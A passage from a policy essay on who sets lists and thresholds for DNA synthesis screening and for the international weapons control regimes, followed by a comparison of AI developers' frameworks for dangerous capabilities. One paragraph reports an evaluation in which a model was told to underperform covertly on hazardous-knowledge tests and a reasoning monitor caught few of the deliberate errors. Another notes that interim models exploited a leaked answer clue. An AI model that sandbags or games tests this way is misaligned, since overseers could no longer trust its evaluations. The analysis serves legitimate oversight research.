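If money is short, NIST might reuse a fixed set of test sequences. Developers would gradually learn what was in it and adjust their screeners to pass. Hopkins and Mehta warn that without validated ways to measure what a screener detects, a mandate may become a "compliance exercise" with little security value. They think reliable methods are now emerging, partly from NIST's own work. NIST is in a better position than it was in 2023, because it has since compared several screeners on a test set and has been working on monthly tests with outside organisations.

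The timetable is still tight. NIST must write its standards before it can verify a screener against them, and suppliers need a verified screener to qualify for HHS's list, so a delay at NIST would delay every later step. If no screener had passed by October 2027, researchers would have no approved supplier to buy from, and the government would almost certainly have to postpone the deadline. It could also lower the standard so that enough screeners pass, which outsiders would be less likely to notice than a postponement.

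### Orders and machines outside the policy

The policy covers only people and organisations that take federal life-sciences money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US human pathogen research has no federal funding. That figure may understate the problem, because someone planning an attack doesn't need a research grant and could order as a private customer from a company that has never sought a place on HHS's list.

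Supporters of the design hope its influence will spread through the market. The Venter Institute argued in 2015 that federally funded researchers make up so much of the US market for double-stranded DNA that restricting their purchases would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. In 王's report, Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to screen all their customers. That seems likely for a supplier that mostly serves universities, because running two ordering systems would be a nuisance. But NTI points out that nothing requires such a supplier to screen its private customers, and that a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but doesn't say how.

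The new central reports would not close the loophole that Esvelt sees, in which an attacker could buy many pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them together.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only within the United States and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She adds that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, so the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. She thinks screening is necessary, but also wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural epidemic as well as an attack.

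The problem she raises with old machines seems the easiest to address. Congress or the funding agencies could pay for a buyback, or require funded laboratories to retire unscreened machines by a certain date. Screening cannot address the other methods she raises, which is a reason not to judge the policy as if DNA orders were the only route to a pathogen.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

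Companies that ask to be regulated may benefit from the rules. Hopkins and Mehta point out that large suppliers can comply with screening rules more easily than small ones, and so stand to gain from them. Even sensible rules can protect established companies in this way, and this form of capture can happen without anyone bribing or misleading an official.

Fixed costs are the main reason. If qualifying and staying qualified cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, a supplier with a million orders a year would pay 20 cents an order, while one with 10,000 would pay $20. Since many orders are for short, cheap pieces of DNA, the smaller supplier might have to leave the market or, worse for security, sell only to private customers, where the policy doesn't apply.

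Large suppliers may therefore support the rules because honest companies lose business to careless ones, as Gammack describes, or because they want to make life harder for smaller competitors. The same company may have both motives. The details of what suppliers ask for would help to distinguish them. A company that wants fewer competitors has a reason to oppose free screening software or help for small suppliers, while one that mainly wants fair competition does not.

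Hopkins and Mehta propose a larger American industry of independent screening companies, so that small suppliers can buy a screening service instead of building their own. They want clear, public NIST standards, tax incentives and a NIST-backed certificate that companies could use to sell abroad. More competition would make it harder for a single vendor to dominate rule-making. But vendors would still share an interest in a test they can pass, and NIST would be promoting the industry while judging its products. This would add to an existing tension, because NIST's mission already includes promoting American industrial competitiveness.

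Free screeners may protect better against capture. Suppliers can license SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism for free, but the non-profits that run them may struggle to pay for repeated verification if NIST charges the full cost. NIST could waive its fees for non-profits and publish how many small suppliers apply for approval and how many succeed.

### Who would hold the powers under proposed laws

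Because the November policy is an executive document, a later president can replace it as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 framework. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations. A supplier is less likely to invest in screening if it expects the requirement to disappear. ARI wanted Congress to put screening into law and to include a process for updating the technical rules without new legislation. The 2004 smallpox law shows why such a process matters. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law because it defined the virus so broadly, but only Congress can repeal or amend a statute.

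The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would leave those details to officials. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced it in January 2026, and Hopkins and Mehta call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The secretary of commerce would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the executive branch would review its existing powers over biosecurity and start filling the gaps. Because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, one department would both require screening and test the tools, and HHS would have a smaller role than it has now.

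A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives. On 12 November 2026, NTI was still urging the sponsors to combine the two bills into the law it has proposed for all suppliers, which would also bind resellers and benchtop manufacturers. Under that law, Commerce would have a year to issue the rules, and NIST's tests would include AI-designed sequences. If the bills don't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce them again. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

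State legislators have tried to act sooner. A Maryland bill of 2021 would have required the state health department to write screening guidelines and certify suppliers, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without a certificate. A technology trade group objected that screening needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. California's Assembly Bill 1864, which Marc Berman introduced in February 2026, would require screening within the state. It was still pending when Hopkins and Mehta checked in June. Gammack supports California's effort but also objects to a patchwork, because a customer can easily order from another state. That is a good argument for a federal law, but it gives states little reason to wait if Congress fails to pass one.

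Other governments divide the powers differently.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks suppliers | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol | Member companies | Each member, for itself | Members | In use since 2009 |
| US policy, NSTM-6 | The White House and NIST | NIST, with HHS keeping the supplier list | Buyers with federal life-sciences funding, and their suppliers | In phases until October 2027 |
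| S. 3741 | Commerce Department | NIST would host tests of tools | Gene synthesis suppliers | Senate bill |
| EU Biotech Act | EU legislators | Member states | Businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposal; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Science ministry | No comparable enforcement | Nobody; it is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| New Zealand bill | Parliament, with details left to regulators | A matter for the regulators' framework | Private suppliers as well as public bodies | Stalled in early 2026 |

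The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The act would put the duty directly on sellers and manufacturers, which would close the gap that the American policy leaves for privately funded customers. Member states would have to audit suppliers according to risk, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. That would deter a large company much more than losing a few customers would. But 27 governments would do the checking. Some have far more biosecurity experts than others, and a supplier might prefer to set up where audits are lenient.

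The United Kingdom's guidance is much the same as the American guidance of 2023. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and customers should declare any sequences of concern and explain their work in advance. Hopkins and Mehta note that the UK guidance has no enforcement mechanism comparable to the American condition on research funding. The United Kingdom would be only a "partial adopter" under the categories in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, which separates countries with binding rules from those that rely mainly on guidance.

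New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require screening of DNA orders and leave regulators to work out the procedure. The bill would also change the rules on genetically modified organisms. The governing parties could not agree on those changes, and by March 2026 the whole bill was in doubt.

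## How do international regimes agree on a list or a limit, and change it?

DNA suppliers sell across borders, but each government decides for itself what to control. One order can therefore fall under several lists at once.

### One order, three lists

In an invented example, a veterinary institute in Kenya orders a gene from a livestock virus. The supplier is in Germany, and an American company runs the screener. Kenya doesn't restrict the virus, because it already circulates there. The European Union requires an export licence for it, but the virus isn't on NIST's list. A screener that used only NIST's list would pass the order, and the supplier could break German law by shipping it. If the virus were instead on NIST's list but not the European one, the screener would flag an order that was legal in both countries.

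SecureDNA's regional tags would settle this by applying the law of the country where the supplier operates. The German company would learn that it needed a licence, and each government could keep its own list. But an attacker could look for a supplier in a country whose list is short.

Under a strictest-rule policy, the screener would flag anything on any of the lists. If each of three lists independently included 1% of harmless items by mistake and missed 10% of dangerous ones, together they would miss $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, of the dangerous items, but they would flag $1 - 0.99^3$, or about 3%, of the harmless ones. Real lists are copied from one another, so the gain in coverage would be smaller. A single government could also hold up research everywhere by adding an entry.

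A reasonable compromise would apply the strictest rule to a few agents that could start an epidemic and regional tags to everything else. Governments would still have to agree on those few agents, and four existing bodies offer different ways to do that.

| Regime | Who proposes a change | Who decides | How long it takes | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Participating states and their experts | All participants, by consensus | Varies; national laws may follow more than a year later | All other states, including China and Russia |
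| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | A 41-member council, then all members if one objects | About a year without an objection; 20 months for Novichok | States outside the treaty; companies |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Agency staff and advisers | The agency, under its governing board | No timetable; the main figures date from the 1970s | Most member states, unless they sit on the board |
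| ISO | National standards bodies and ISO committees | National standards bodies, by qualified majority | Usually about three years | Countries without a voting member |

### The Australia Group

In the 1980s, UN investigators learned that some of the ingredients and equipment for the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq war had come from Western states. Fifteen states and the European Commission set up the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their export controls, according to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). The group added biological weapons in 1991 and now keeps five lists, two of which name pathogens and toxins.

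Its lists cover some genes as well as whole organisms. They include any gene specific to a listed virus, but a gene specific to a listed bacterium only if that gene is hazardous in itself or could make an organism more harmful. This difference helps to explain why the four screeners in the 2023 test agreed about the orbiviruses but not about the bacterium *Francisella*, for which someone had to judge what each gene does.

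Licensing and policy officials discuss changes to the lists at an Implementation Meeting and adopt them by consensus, so any participant can block an entry. The changes usually need no further approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, the group sometimes uses a silence procedure, in which a change passes if nobody objects before a deadline.

The decision has no legal force until governments write it into their own rules, which can take longer than reaching agreement. In *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015), the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put into effect recommendations that were already 19 months old. A supplier following national law could have been using an outdated list throughout that period.

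The Australia Group publishes the factors it considers when it adds or removes an item, and it revised them in June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). Its discussions are confidential, so outsiders can read the criteria and the list but may struggle to find out how the group applied the criteria.

Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the three comparable export control regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear technology, and conventional arms. Russia takes part in all three but not in the Australia Group. But the group meets only once or twice a year, and its participants hesitate to control a new technology if they might lose business. For items not on the lists, they have catch-all controls, which let officials stop an export they suspect is meant for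 a weapon.

Joining also requires consensus. An applicant must make, export or transship controlled items, so a country that only buys them cannot qualify. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. Other states can promise to follow the guidelines and lists as "adherents", who receive briefings but cannot vote. Albania and Montenegro became adherents in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan ten years earlier, according to the June statement by the Australia Group (2026).

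### How Novichok joined the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, bans all chemical weapons. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* sets out how to change the schedules.

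1. Any member state may send a proposal to the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.
2. The director-general circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council, on which 41 states sit, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
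5. If anyone objects, all the members decide at their next conference.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, unless the council or conference chooses another period.

The conference tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A single objection can therefore delay a change to the schedules without blocking it. But an amendment to the treaty's main text fails if one state votes against it.

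The members first changed the schedules after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about the programme by the 1990s, but they kept Novichoks out of the treaty negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new kind of weapon, according to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) in *Updating the CWC*. Partly because of this information hazard, the schedules omitted a known danger for more than twenty years.

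On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Officials kept closely to the timetable. The director-general's evaluation is dated 14 December, 59 days after the proposal, and the council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after it, according to the decisions reproduced in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). Russia, which denied any part in the Salisbury attack, dissociated itself from the council's consensus but did not break it, according to a Canadian diplomat quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Chemical arms group agrees to ban Salisbury attack poison* (2019).

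Russia instead objected in April, within the 90 days. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and described one of the chemicals as "theoretical", Arms Control Today reported. Russia had also made a rival five-part proposal. One part covered carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The OPCW's staff found that four parts met the criteria for Schedule 1 but the fifth might not. Russia refused to remove the fifth part, and the council had rejected the whole package in February.

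Russia dropped the fifth part in September. On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. The process took almost 20 months from the first proposal, but would have taken about a year without Russia's objection.

The procedure worked well under the circumstances. Two hostile camps could each propose chemicals, and technical staff tested both proposals against the same written criteria. The rivalry also produced a longer list. Politics still left odd gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the members listed two whole families from the Western proposal but only a single compound from a third, related family. A weapon-maker could look for an unlisted close relative of that compound.

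Industry had no vote, and the US Commerce Department did not ask companies how the additions might affect their business until August 2019, seven months after the council had backed the Western proposal. The delay mattered little for Novichoks, which have no known peaceful use, but a similar delay would be much more serious for a gene used in vaccine research.

### The significant quantity of nuclear material

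The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material into weapons. The standard inspection agreement, which its board approved in 1971, commits the agency to the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agreement gives no figures for these quantities, and the IAEA later set the main ones at 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

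The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, including material that would be lost during manufacture. The figures go back to estimates that a group of experts gave the UN secretary-general in 1967, and the IAEA adopted them in the 1970s on the advice of a standing group of outside specialists. Because the figures are not in the treaties, the agency can revise them without parliamentary ratification, but it has kept those for plutonium and enriched uranium for about half a century.

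Critics have long called the IAEA's figures too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US government has since declassified the statement that 4 kg is hypothetically enough. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the figures about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They reasoned that a competent designer could make a small but devastating weapon with much less material than the IAEA assumed.

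The agency's defenders reply that the figures describe a first, fairly crude weapon and serve as a planning goal for inspections, not as a safe amount to lose. This is a fair account of their purpose, but it does not answer the criticism if a state could build its first weapon with half as much.

A lower figure would also be hard to enforce. Consider a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure the total with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must ignore any apparent loss smaller than 1.645 standard errors. To have a 90% chance of crossing that line, a real loss must be 1.282 standard errors larger still:

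$$(1.645 + 1.282) \times 80 \approx 234 \text{ kg}$$

That is about 29 significant quantities. Inspectors also use cameras, seals and more frequent measurements, so the calculation overstates how much a state could take unnoticed. But cutting the significant quantity to 1 kg would not make measurements more accurate. It would mainly force the agency to spend much more or admit more often that it had missed its goal.

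An agency that must meet the limit it sets has a reason not to change that limit. NIST will be in a similar position when it chooses a matching rule and then has to pay for tests of it. A good safeguard would be to publish both the amount experts consider dangerous and the amount inspectors can reliably detect, so that readers could tell whether a limit reflects scientific judgement or a shortage of money or equipment. Separating the two would also help with the training-compute limits that some governments apply to AI models.

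### ISO 20688-2

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, published ISO 20688-2, a voluntary standard for making synthetic genes and checking their quality. It includes requirements for biosecurity screening.

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, such as China's, and others are private organisations, such as the American National Standards Institute. A national body or an ISO committee proposes a standard, and the committee's participating members vote on whether to start work on it. Experts nominated by those members write a draft and revise it in response to comments. The national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on it. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO reviews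 each standard at least every five years.

No single country has a veto in ISO, which is an advantage over the Australia Group. But in practice, influence depends on who can spare an expert for several years of meetings. Large companies can pay their staff to attend, while a university in a poor country may be unable to. ISO also sells its standards, so a small supplier has to pay to read the requirements it is supposed to meet.

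A standard that is open to revision every few years works well for procedures, such as how a supplier should train staff or document its decisions, but poorly for a list of dangerous sequences, because a new virus could spread around the world before the committee had finished its first draft.

Voluntary standards can become harder to avoid. Customers can write them into contracts, and World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If the United States aligned its screening policy with ISO standards, as Hopkins recommends, companies in other countries would have a stronger commercial reason to follow those standards.

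### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no list

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. This general-purpose prohibition depends on what the material is for, not on its name. The convention has no official list of agents and no body to verify compliance.

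The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed them on its territory. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, and many officials doubted that such weapons had much military value. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme after signing. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

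Governments tried to fix this from 1995 to 2001 by negotiating a protocol with declarations, visits to laboratories, and lists of agents to help decide what states had to declare. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and could expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. Brockmann writes that the Australia Group was another major point of contention because some states objected to its export controls.

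Biology makes verification harder too. A few bacteria can multiply into a large stock within days, so the convention could not copy the IAEA's method of counting material against a fixed quantity, which works for plutonium because a stolen kilogram does not grow. Much of the equipment is also the same whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon.

The best argument for a general-purpose prohibition is that it covers agents nobody has thought of yet. If a treaty banned only the items on a list, a government could lawfully develop anything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has such a prohibition alongside its schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz note that this made using a Novichok as a weapon illegal even before Novichoks were added to the schedules in 2020. Listing them added duties to declare them and accept inspections.

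A prohibition based on purpose is a safer way to define what is forbidden than a list, but it is of little use to screeners because they cannot tell what a customer intends. Inspectors also need a list, because they have to know which laboratories to visit before they can ask what the work is for.

The chemical treaty's combination of a general ban and a list would suit DNA screening well. A law could forbid suppliers to fill any order that they know or suspect is meant for a weapon, and a list could set which orders they examine first. Suppliers would then have no excuse for shipping an unlisted virus to a customer who had said something alarming. But the ban would help only if a person saw the warning signs, and usually nobody would look at an order for an unlisted sequence.

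### The biological convention's talks in 2026

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen it, which put verification back on the agenda after two decades of deadlock. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, described only modest progress in February.

By the end of the ninth session on 21 August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure is based on word count, and the remaining 6.5% could contain the hardest disputes. On verification, delegates had settled almost all the sub-paragraphs about what future discussions might cover, but they had not agreed on an inspection system.

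The draft would also create two permanent mechanisms, one to organise international cooperation and assistance and the other to review developments in science and technology. The second could warn governments about new dangers, which would be useful to anyone who keeps a reference list, but the convention itself would still have no list of agents.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic about a deal in December, but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session before its mandate expires runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations timetable for the *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). If the group fails, the convention's next review conference, in 2027, may be reluctant to pay for another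 four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately about using another forum.

The treaty with the widest authority over biological weapons is therefore unlikely to supply a common list for DNA screening soon, and suppliers will continue to rely on lists written by smaller groups.

### When a few states' lists spread

The Australia Group has 42 participating states, none of them in Africa, but its lists are used well beyond those states. In 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states to have effective export controls. Most states that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists, often by copying the European Union's list, which includes them. Brockmann calls the group's lists "de facto international standards". The Common Mechanism and SecureDNA also draw on official control lists, so the group's choices may affect a laboratory even in a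 country that has never adopted them.

The Australia Group emphasises that other countries use its lists in their "own sovereign export control systems". That is a reasonable defence where a government chooses to copy the lists, but it barely applies to the Kenyan institute in the example, because its German supplier must obey them whatever Kenya decides.

The US policy could have a similar effect without the consensus of even a small group. Hopkins argues that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening worldwide through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. If a Chinese or European supplier adopts a NIST-verified screener for its American customers and then uses it for everyone, a NIST official's decision about a gene could delay an order in Nairobi or São Paulo.

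States outside the Australia Group objected to its role long before DNA screening became a public issue. During the chemical weapons negotiations, non-aligned states argued that the treaty's article on economic and technical development would prohibit barriers to the chemical trade. The group's participants replied that their controls served the treaty's purpose. Some governments have since told researchers that they see little benefit in the group's guidelines because they already regulate the items named under the treaties.

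China has taken these complaints to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted China's resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and many states understood them as accusing export control groups of denying others the benefits of science. Every Australia Group state voted against the resolutions or abstained. India, a participant, abstained all three times. Kazakhstan, which follows the group's lists as an adherent, voted in favour each time, which suggests that a government can accept the lists and still object to how a few states control technology.

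The votes are weaker evidence about DNA screening. Brockmann says that support for the resolutions also reflected grievances about sanctions, individual licensing decisions and other restrictions. China is competing with the United States for technological leadership and has its own reasons to weaken American export controls. A health ministry in a country that voted yes might still welcome a free screener that stopped someone from ordering a dangerous virus.

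There is also a strong case for letting a small group of countries act first. An epidemic would spread beyond the countries that wrote the list, and the biological convention's members have failed for decades to agree on verification. Requiring every state's consent before adding a virus could leave suppliers without protection for years.

But the list-keepers could act quickly and still hear from outsiders. The Australia Group and NIST could copy part of the chemical treaty's procedure by letting any government propose an entry or a removal and evaluating each proposal in writing within 60 days. They could still add urgent threats at once and keep the final decision. Without joining the group, a country whose farmers faced a neglected crop disease could then have it considered for listing, and one whose laboratories needed a listed gene could argue for its removal.

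## Who decides which AI capabilities are dangerous?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models began writing their own definitions of dangerous capabilities in 2023. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since added broader definitions, but these mostly describe the harm to be avoided and let each company decide which abilities could cause it. No international body keeps a list of dangerous AI capabilities, as the Australia Group does for pathogens.

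### How a developer's framework works

A developer's safety framework has much the same parts as a DNA screening rule. The company chooses the categories of harm it will watch for, which serve as its reference list. For each category, it describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will require stronger safeguards. Its staff choose tests for whether a model has reached that level and set a pass mark for each test. Executives judge the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. NIST will do most of these jobs for DNA screening, but an AI developer does all of them itself. It may invite outsiders to help with the testing.

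OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, on the April 2025 revision, sets five conditions for putting a risk on the list. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. Requiring a risk to be measurable could exclude serious dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI puts less understood emerging risks in a separate research category.

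The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. OpenAI now covers the subject again, as harmful manipulation, in a second document, written for regulators. It apparently does so because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess.

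### Biological and chemical weapons in three frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have at least one threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 for short.

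| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful assistance" to "novice" actors in creating known severe threats | Critical: helping an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the full engineering cycle without human intervention | The company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
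| Google DeepMind | Giving actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Internal councils |

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping a beginner make a known weapon and helping an expert invent a new one. But their thresholds use words like "meaningful" and "significantly", which nobody can measure until someone defines them more precisely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the High threshold could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

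Anthropic's footnotes specify that, for CB-2, the new weapon must be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, but lack expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Anthropic also compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the best AI models were those of 2023. This fixed baseline is sensible because if testers compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small improvements might never reach the threshold. OpenAI's framework similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

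### From a sentence to a pass mark

Staff still have to turn these sentences into numbers. For the High threshold, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of whether it could solve practical laboratory problems. On a set of 322 virology questions, the pass mark was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra got 56%. On another test, Astra refused to answer many of the questions and scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, because a refusal may hide knowledge, and this rule raised the score to 90%, above the mark. Astra scored above the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

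For the Critical threshold, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests with three new ones. It says that setting a mark for the new tests is "difficult", and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the mark on all four current tests. It came closest on the test OpenAI kept, which asks a model to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. If OpenAI had set the mark at 0.5, Astra would have reached it, as would its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

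OpenAI thus changed the tests, set new thresholds and judged the model in a single document. There is no sign that this altered the outcome, since Astra also failed both retired tests by wide margins. OpenAI also had good reason to retire one of them, because some interim versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in a label that the testers had left in the software.

These tests also depend on the model trying. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back in the real tests. But OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly held back. A score below the threshold is therefore weaker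 evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

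OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. The announcement contained no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

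Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer treats a model as dangerous until evidence shows that it is safe. In the 2023 comparison of DNA screeners, some presumed that an unclear sequence was dangerous and others that it was harmless. OpenAI presumed danger, which was reasonable while the tests were incomplete, because a company can still release a model later if the delay turns out to be a mistake.

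OpenAI declared the threshold met on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI discounted the result because the model might have learned about those flaws in training. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on 20 more recent flaws, and found two previously unknown ones in the process.

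The strongest evidence came from trials that OpenAI's own experts supervised. According to the system card, which followed two days later, Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also turned an ordinary user's access into full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI responsibly withheld the products' names because their makers might not yet have repaired the flaws, but this meant that outsiders could not repeat the trials on which the decision mostly rested.

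Irregular, an outside company, ran its own tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since both of OpenAI's conditions refer to hardened systems, Irregular's results would not have been enough to declare the threshold met. The two companies may have tested different products under different conditions.

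OpenAI therefore rated its model as more dangerous than the outside evidence alone would support. The rating came with delays and restrictions that the publicity from claiming exceptional ability would hardly justify on its own.

OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after declaring that it had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, both during development and before release. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The judgement about safeguards mattered at least as much as the one about capability, and it was harder to check. OpenAI gave the public a summary of an internal report, without details that might help attackers.

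### Claude Opus 5.5 and the wording of CB-2

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The CB-2 finding depended on a definition that Anthropic had reworded four months earlier, on 26 May, to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its change log. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of company policies, says that the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic considers the change a clarification.

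That description is generous. The new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could give an expert team a great deal of help without replacing one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording is clearer, and Anthropic may have been right that it describes the danger better. But the change could decide a borderline case, and Anthropic, which would have to act on the result, chose the wording.

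Outsiders can read Anthropic's evidence in the system card for a new model and in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. They would struggle to repeat the tests, because the public version has filters designed to block dangerous biological questions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model both crosses a separate threshold, for automating AI research, and has a heavily redacted public report, so a finding on CB-2 does not trigger one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board and have no financial stake in the company, can ask for a review anyway. At least 200 employees also see the complete Risk Report and can object, though they would be criticising their own employer.

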